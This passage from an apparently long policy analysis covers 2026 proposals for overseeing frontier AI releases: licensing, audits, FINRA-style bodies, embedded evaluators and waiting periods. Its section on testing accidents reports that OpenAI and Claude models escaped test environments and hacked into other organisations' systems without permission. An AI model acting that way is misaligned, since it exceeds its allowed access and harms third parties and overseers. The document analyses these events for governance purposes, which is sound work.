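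| Limited launch of GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices | Previews and tests by CAISI | None | None, since the limits were officially voluntary |
| Reviews under the August framework | Officials from several agencies | Up to 30 days of access | None | None made public |

A real licensing system would have given the companies more protection. A drug maker that the FDA turns down, for example, can seek a hearing and appeal in court. Conner mainly worries about abuse. A president could delay one company's model while letting through a model from a rival his family had invested in, or give one political party early access as a "trusted partner", without outsiders knowing. He has no evidence that either has happened. He accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he wants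 Congress to require disclosure and court review. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Accidents during testing

In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed an incident.

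A review shortly before release comes too late to prevent accidents like these, because the models escaped while their developers were still testing them. At the August meeting, officials had encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Axios reported in September that the framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents involving unreleased models. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to regulators, but Congress had not passed a law saying what counts as an incident or who should investigate it.

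The accidents led some people to conclude that companies should no longer decide what to disclose. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called the companies' voluntary reports insufficient and asked for mandatory reporting, powers to investigate and more information about how companies use models internally. This argument grew stronger on 29 September, when the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. The White House announced the same day that the industry would police itself.

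### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day. "Super intelligence" is the president's new name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company should establish:

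- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

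Banks and other large companies organise their risk management in much the same way. Carried out properly, the plan would fill gaps, since many companies' safety frameworks had made no provision for internal audit. But the auditor judges whether the controls work, so a company could pass with controls that reliably kept the risk at a level the public would never accept. The auditor also reports its findings to the company's own board, which still decides whether to proceed.

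The Accord creates no legal requirements, although it raises the possibility of making its measures law later. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

A company that advertised independent audits and did not carry them out could still face a charge of deception under American consumer law. An agency would have to bring that charge and show that the claim mattered to customers.

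### Consumer protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law, was already investigating. CBS News reported in October that the agency had confirmed issuing subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

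The FTC can demand documents without proof of wrongdoing. It must have reason to believe that a company has broken the law before it brings a case, and it must normally prove this by a preponderance of the evidence to win. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. This weighing of harm against benefit resembles the decision threshold, but the government bears the burden of proof and the product stays on sale in the meantime. A company that loses can appeal to a federal court.

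On 12 November a group of nonprofits, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs rely partly on warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

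Here too the plaintiffs must prove their case by a preponderance of the evidence. One test California courts use for an unfair practice weighs its harm against its benefits, so a judge could in principle find that a 5% risk of catastrophe probably exists and that it outweighs the benefits. The plaintiffs would not have to show that a catastrophe is more likely than not. Private plaintiffs must also show that they have already lost money or property because of the practice, which may be a harder obstacle for people worried about a future disaster.

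The plaintiffs could ask for a temporary halt before trial. Judges then consider how likely the plaintiffs are to win and how much harm each side would suffer from the wrong decision. In 1986 Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge in Chicago, wrote this as a formula. If P is the plaintiffs' chance of winning, the court should order the halt when

P × (harm to the plaintiffs without a halt) > (1 − P) × (harm to the defendants from a halt).

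This has the same form as the decision threshold. If the first harm were a thousand times the second, a 0.1% chance of winning would be enough. In practice, courts expect a much stronger case, and a judge would hesitate to stop a whole industry on a disputed estimate of risk. But the court would have to give its reasons in public and allow an appeal, which the Commerce Department did not do in June.

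### Britain tests but does not approve

The British government's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to share and publishes many of its findings, but it still cannot block a release. Anthropic noted in its statement that the institute helped to attack Fable's safeguards before the June launch.

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he planned to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to give the institute more independence from ministers. The government had not put such a bill before Parliament by the end of 2025.

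The institute tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but had no power to approve their release. On 1 December 2026, after OpenAI had released both, the institute reported that they had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in the company's framework.

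Outsiders can examine this evidence and the conditions attached to it, but not the evidence against Fable. Kyle's plan would have secured the institute's access to new models, but a company could still have released one after a bad result.

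## July to December 2026: who should certify, and how to prevent capture and endless delay

By July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis as broadly agreed on a body that would set standards, certify that companies met them and limit access to models it judged too dangerous. Their written proposals have less in common. OpenAI's would let a government tester recommend changes to a model but not block its release. The proposals also differ on who would pay the tester, what it could see, and what would happen to a model if the tester reached no decision.

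### A regulator modelled on aviation

In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that laws requiring disclosure were no longer enough. Anthropic had supported such laws while it was unclear what form the risks would take, because stricter rules might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He thought Claude Mythos had removed that uncertainty by showing what a model could do to computer security. Amodei wanted the government to regulate AI much as the FAA regulates aircraft, with mandatory outside testing and the power to block or reverse a release that posed "unacceptable risks". This power would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

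The same month, Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework for such a law. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would review it. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, use the company's most capable models and question its staff. It could publish anything except confidential information, so the company would not have the kind of veto Anthropic held over METR's review of its August report.

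The framework is less like aviation regulation than the essay suggests. A manufacturer cannot sell an airliner until the FAA has approved the design. Under the framework, a model could go on sale while officials were still reading about it, and they could act only if they found a violation. Anthropic lists four:

- The company has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
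- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company or the evaluator found that a model, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic presents these powers as options and suggests that legislators might start with the lighter ones. Anthropic does not say how large a "significant" risk is. The evaluator would not have to finish before a release, since it reviews the latest risk report. If AI time horizons kept growing at their recent pace, they would more than triple between one report and the next.

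### An industry body modelled on FINRA

In July, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a body for AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The industry would provide most of the new body's money, because expert staff and large-scale testing are expensive. Independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board.

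The body would define frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks, which it would update regularly. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, whether it was open or closed and wherever it came from. The companies would help design the first tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so developers could not train models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

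The idea quickly won support. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the idea's backers, and reports that Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a version under the SEC. In September, OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

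FINRA's record is less encouraging. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it is supposed to protect. Brad Bennett, a former head of its enforcement department, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to follow the rules. For example, a firm that saved $10 million a year by neglecting the rules and paid a $5 million fine every second year would come out $7.5 million a year ahead.

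Kahn also cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". In the first year it had this power, FINRA labeled no firms, but SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises lawyers who bring and defend securities cases, and it chose the 13 firms itself from public records. Even so, there is reason to suspect that FINRA was not looking very hard if it found no candidates in a year.

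An AI body would be more exposed to pressure from its members than FINRA is. FINRA has thousands of member firms, and brokers generally have to belong to it to deal with the public, so no single firm can do it much damage by leaving. The United States has only about five frontier AI developers. If they shared the cost equally, one that left would take away about a fifth of the budget and, while the system was voluntary, access to its models. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, suggest multiyear contracts that tie a company's funding to access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it couldn't withdraw either one without breaking the contract.

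Yoshua Bengio saw the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory one. Hassabis makes the change depend on whether the tests prove "effective and robust", but doesn't say who would decide this. If the companies had much influence over that decision, the voluntary stage could last indefinitely.

### Licensed and embedded evaluators

A government could also license private evaluators and leave the testing to them. Amodei's June essay allows for this, with the government authorising the evaluators and inspecting their work. Competing evaluators may try more approaches than a single agency would, and they can pay salaries that a government cannot. Stein (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in other industries and concluded that the best division of work between public and private auditors depends heavily on the industry and the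 kind of audit.

The small number of companies to assess is a reason to consider public testers for AI. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the OpenAI plan of the same name, points out that governments usually turn to private assessors when officials have too many assessments to handle. With roughly five developers, officials could do the work themselves. They already have access to the classified information that some tests need, and the companies would not be paying them. She accepts that the workload could grow as companies release more models and use more internally, which might justify a mixture of public and private testers.

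Embedded evaluators would work inside a company, whereas most outside evaluators see what the company sends them. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving embedded evaluators access much like an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the company had begun working with some by the end of November. Amodei now wants the law to require every frontier company to do the same. The evaluators would judge whether a company's safety practices were adequate and worked as the company described.

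Embedding evaluators in AI companies would help avoid what happened with Boeing's 737 MAX, when FAA engineers did not know about an important change to the plane's software. Someone who attends meetings and reads internal messages is more likely to notice such a change than someone who reads a finished report. But access is not enough, since the Boeing employees who knew of a failed simulator test apparently never told the FAA. An embedded evaluator also needs a duty to report outside the company and an employer the company cannot influence. Evaluators who spend years alongside the same engineers may come to share their assumptions, so it would make sense to rotate them.

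Embedded evaluators cannot stop a release by themselves. Amodei would give that power to the government, and by November he had extended his proposal to cover training and internal use as well as commercial releases.

### An international body

An American certifier could influence companies abroad by controlling access to the American market. Kahn compares this with the FDA, whose decisions many smaller countries rely on when they approve drugs. This leverage would not work on a foreign government that built a dangerous model for its own army and did not want to sell it. Hassabis hopes that an American body would lead other countries to agree on shared standards. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would accept standards from a body that American companies funded, and they would reserve seats for allied governments from the start. Their plan would make the standards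 more acceptable to allies but leave out China.

Lifland (2026), speaking for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years. That is far longer than the American lead, so he considers China's cooperation essential. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. Companies would build dangerous systems only once people knew "with high confidence" how to do it safely. If China refused, American development would resume, as slowly as the competition allowed.

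Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He supports talks with China on safety, and the two governments have begun setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. To certify systems jointly, they would have to go much further, agreeing on a standard, opening their laboratories to inspection and deciding what to do when their experts disagreed. If each country had a veto over resuming development, either could prolong a pause indefinitely, but without vetoes one might be bound by a judgement it did not trust.

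The table compares the candidates, including the government tester in OpenAI's plan.

| Candidate | Who pays | Access | Standard | Who can block | If there is no decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency in Anthropic's framework | Government, with public or pooled money for evaluators | Full risk reports, top models and answers from staff | No "significant" risk of catastrophe after safeguards | The agency, perhaps only through a court | Release goes ahead |
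| Government tester in OpenAI's plan | Government | Model before release | None for approval | Nobody | Release goes ahead after the deadline |
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly AI companies | Model up to 30 days before release | Pass the body's tests | The body, once the system is compulsory | Unstated; no release if passing is compulsory |
| Embedded evaluators | Unstated | Similar to an employee's | Adequate safety practices | Government, under Amodei's plan | Work continues |
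| International agreement favoured by Lifland | Presumably governments | Depends on the agreement | High confidence in how to build the system safely | Participating governments | Dangerous systems stay forbidden |

### Keeping the evaluator independent

Anthropic's framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the least demanding evaluator. Issuers of mortgage securities did this with rating agencies. Anthropic would require evaluators to disclose their funding, shareholdings, board seats and past employment. It also suggests that the government could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to companies at random. Its other suggestions are to pay evaluators from a common industry fund and to require a cooling-off period before they take a job with a company they have assessed.

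The Gujarat reform combined random assignment and central payment with surprise repeat measurements, but there is no equivalent way to check an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The nearest substitute is Anthropic's rating system, which scores evaluators on how well they argue rather than on whether their conclusions were right, so a lenient evaluator who wrote carefully could score well for years. Random assignment is also optional in the framework, which recommends it particularly for "high-stakes cases". Where it isn't used, the company would presumably keep choosing its evaluator.

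A pooled fund keeps an evaluator's income from depending on any one company's goodwill, but if the companies controlled the fund jointly, evaluators might still avoid conclusions that all of them disliked. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would put an independent nonprofit in charge, with advice from companies and civil society. This would also reduce the risk of breaking antitrust law, which can apply when competitors pool their money. Assessors would have to show that they have found flaws in AI systems before and that their own security is good.

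The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and proposes taking the choice of auditor away from companies. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. Most of the technical work would stay outside the government, partly because, the paper argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. A government-run clearinghouse could still face political pressure, although a politician who wanted a particular verdict would have to influence both the assignment and the auditor.

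The main weakness is that the fees would be voluntary, so a careless company could stay out and continue to hire its own evaluator or none. Participation might become nearly compulsory if large customers or insurers insisted on an accredited audit. Otherwise, the clearinghouse would mostly examine the more careful companies.

Nguyen and colleagues focus on the standards and would separate three jobs: defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, building the shared testing equipment, and carrying out the tests. AI companies could pay for the equipment, but no industry money would fund the standards. Organisations with a record of serving the public would run the tests. They suggest pairing a research institution that can handle classified work, such as RAND, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Two of the three writers have advised the government on AI, one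 at the NSA and one at the national standards institute.

Keeping industry money out of the standards is the strongest part of this plan, because a lenient standard lets every company off, not just the clients of one lenient tester. Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's proposal to have government testers develop their methods with the companies, arguing that a neutral law resting on benchmarks written by industry is "in effect, an industry regime". The separation cannot be complete, because testers also set part of the standard when they decide how many attempts to give a model or whether a half-finished attack counts as a success. Pathologists did the same when they classified doubtful tumours in the dioxin study. Testers would have to publish these choices so that the writers of the standard could check them.

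### METR's ties

People who worry about capture disagree over whether an evaluator such as METR is independent enough. METR does not charge AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. A sceptic can object that METR's staff belong to the same small professional community as the people they assess, and that METR needs the companies' permission to access their next models.

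METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, and Anthropic changed its first risk report in response to METR's criticisms. This is good evidence that METR does not simply approve what it is shown, but weaker evidence that it never softens a judgement, because outsiders cannot see the criticisms a reviewer decides not to make.

Excluding everyone with ties to the industry would rule out most of the people able to do the work. Khan thinks movement between companies and evaluators is almost unavoidable for this reason, and recommends that former employees stay out of decisions about their old companies and wait before going back. The Trump administration was stricter with CAISI, the government's own testing body. According to Kahn, it replaced its first choice of director because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director resigned in July after about three months. A ban on hiring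 people from AI companies would also leave those companies in control of access to their models. A legal right to examine models, which Anthropic's framework would create, would do more for METR's independence than such a ban.

### Is a company-backed law itself capture?

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Others had made similar accusations about Hassabis's plan. In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted the need for guardrails but objected to the largest companies writing them.

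The accusation has a respectable basis in George Stigler's theory that established companies welcome rules newcomers cannot afford. If an evaluation costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million, but 0.02% for one with $50 billion. A standards body that can coordinate a slowdown raises a further concern, because competitors who agree to produce less are acting like a cartel. The government would have to authorise and supervise any such agreement.

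Amodei's and Hassabis's proposals exempt small developers. Anthropic's would not apply to a startup that earned less than $500 million a year from AI and spent less than $1 billion on research. Khan calls OpenAI's requirements a possible "tollbooth" at the point where a growing company reaches the frontier, and Anthropic's could be one too. The evaluation in the example would still cost little compared with reaching the frontier, since it would take 1% of a $1 billion research budget.

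Some of Amodei's proposals would cost the companies money, which is also evidence against the charge. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and does not want compliance with federal law to protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both positions, although he considers Anthropic's own safety practices "woefully inadequate". A company seeking protection from state laws and lawsuits would normally ask for the opposite. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* does propose that federal law override state laws on the same frontier risks, which might happen before the federal system was ready to replace them.

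Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires showing that the industry has moved policy away from the public interest. Nobody can show that yet, because none of the proposals is law. The critics' motives are not proof either way. Cohere, which came last in SaferAI's comparison of safety frameworks, has its own reasons to dislike strict rules. Sacks had supported Hassabis's plan in July because he preferred self-regulation to government control. His two positions are consistent if the danger is companies using the state's power against their rivals. But Hassabis's body could also keep a rival's model off the American market once its tests became compulsory, and the large companies would pay most of its costs.

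### When the tester misses its deadline

Both the June executive order and Hassabis's plan allow up to 30 days for a review. The order leaves companies free to release a model when the time is up. Hassabis does not say what would happen if a review were unfinished once models had to pass before release.

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, within a period set by law. If CAISI ran out of time, staff or equipment, the developer could release the model "without penalty". The 1938 drug law similarly let a drug go on sale if the FDA missed its deadline. OpenAI's plan is weaker in one respect, because the FDA could refuse a drug if it finished in time, while CAISI could only recommend precautions. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, so if CAISI missed the deadline, customers and officials would not get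 this information before the release.

OpenAI argues that no single government office should be able to hold back a useful product, whether through caution or lack of staff. Khan agrees that it is valuable to avoid a government censor but objects that the requirement would be weakest when the tester was busiest. If CAISI could properly examine ten models a year and companies submitted twenty, half would go out without a full evaluation. A draft bill in the House of Representatives implies a budget of about $100 million a year, and Khan expects expert staff and classified computing facilities to be the hardest to fund. She suggests giving the tester a limited extension instead of letting the model through automatically.

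To see what is at stake, take a regulator that does have the power to block. After 30 days its tests are inconclusive, and it thinks a model 95% likely to be safe. If safe, the model will bring benefits of 10 a month for a year, or 120 in all. If unsafe, it will cause a loss of 6,000. The decision threshold is 6,000/6,120, or about 98%, so the model falls short. If the law releases it automatically, the expected value is

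0.95 × 120 − 0.05 × 6,000 = −186.

If the law keeps it off the market, the expected value is zero. Now suppose that a two-month extension would let the regulator catch four in five unsafe models without rejecting any safe ones. The chance of releasing an unsafe model falls to 1%, and a safe model loses 20 of its 120 in benefits. The expected value is

0.95 × 100 − 0.01 × 6,000 = 35.

| What happens after 30 days | Expected value | Who loses if the model is safe | Who loses if the model is unsafe |
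|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic release | −186 | Nobody | The public, 6,000 |
| No release | 0 | Developer and customers, 120 | Nobody |
| Two more months of tests | 35 | Developer and customers, 20 | The public, 6,000, in one case out of five |

The evidence is the same in every row, but a wrong decision harms different people. If the model is released automatically, a mistake harms members of the public, many of whom may never have used it. If the model is kept off the market, a mistake harms the developer and customers who would have benefited.

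The ranking depends on how large a loss an unsafe model would cause. If the loss were only 600, automatic release would be worth 84, the extension 89, and permanent refusal still nothing. The extension is valuable only because the regulator learns something during it. If nobody did any work during the two months and the original model were then released automatically, the expected value would be −205, worse than releasing it at once.

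The default also changes how people behave before the deadline. A developer gains by answering questions slowly if the regulator's silence means release. If silence means refusal, the developer has a strong reason to cooperate, but the regulator can avoid blame by never deciding. Allowing the regulator one fixed-length extension per model limits both problems, whereas with unlimited renewals it could defer approval forever. Deadlines have their own risks, since the FDA's decisions bunched just before its deadlines, although researchers still dispute whether this made the decisions less safe.

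### Limits on the agency and fast courts

Anthropic's framework would treat an inconclusive evaluation differently depending on the cause. If the evaluator had too little time or access, that would be a violation, and the agency could seek to stop the company from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. In OpenAI's plan, by contrast, the developer can release the model if time runs out. If the evaluator had everything it needed and still could not tell whether the model was dangerous, there would be no violation under Anthropic's framework, and the model would stay on sale.

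This second result follows from Anthropic's suggestion that officials be allowed to act only on the listed violations, not on their own assessment of risk. This limit would make it harder to punish a company for political reasons, which was a realistic concern after the Pentagon had a say in whether Fable could return. It would also prevent officials from acting on a danger they saw but the company and its evaluator had both missed. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements given the current state of the science. He would still give the government the power to block, because he trusts companies even less to weigh their own risks against the public interest.

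Anthropic also suggests that the agency might have to sue instead of imposing a penalty directly. Ordinary litigation could take years, so the framework allows fast-tracked cases and, when a catastrophe is imminent, temporary restrictions that would expire after a set period unless a court upheld them. Any company could challenge a decision through expedited review. The agency would also have to treat equally capable models alike.

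Had these rules applied when Commerce shut down Fable in June, the government might still have acted within a day, but it would have had to identify a violation and persuade a judge before the temporary order ran out. The drawback is that release would be the default after an inconclusive court case. If the government had strong but incomplete evidence of danger, its restriction could lapse because the court had not finished. Judges could reduce this risk by extending the order while they considered the evidence, provided the agency was still testing the model.

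### A wait that needs no verdict

Amodei's November proposal for a waiting period avoids some of these difficulties because nobody has to certify anything. A company that trained a model significantly more capable than its last would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. The aim is to prevent models from building their successors faster than people can understand them. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The company could still use the model for other work unless another rule prevented this.

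A fixed wait is easier to enforce than a judgement about risk, though officials would still have to decide which models were significantly more capable. Its value depends mainly on how people use the time. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini took three months, so it would barely have fitted into the longest version of the wait. A shorter or more intensive review could finish sooner, particularly if embedded evaluators already knew the company.

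Lifland used his group's forecasting model to estimate how much the wait would slow AI progress. He assumed, generously, that it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they depend on a model of a process that has never happened. The estimates suggest that the wait would provide useful time, but much less than the many years Lifland thinks safety research needs.

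Anthropic has adopted a smaller version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that following this rule would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the promise hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a dangerous level, so the waits would total 84 days. Each wait would be about as long as METR had for its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1.

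*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its methods for making the model behave as intended. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Because research continued in the meantime, Lifland's model estimates that this delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The security work may still justify the training delay, since it protects the model from theft.

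A compulsory wait would spare a careful company from losing ground to its American rivals, but its length would still require judgement. Amodei would let the agency extend the 60 to 90 days, but an extension without a stated reason or a final date could become an indefinite delay like the one European applicants faced with genetically modified crops. The agency could avoid this by stating with each extension which question it was trying to answer, who was working on it and when the restriction would end if they found nothing.
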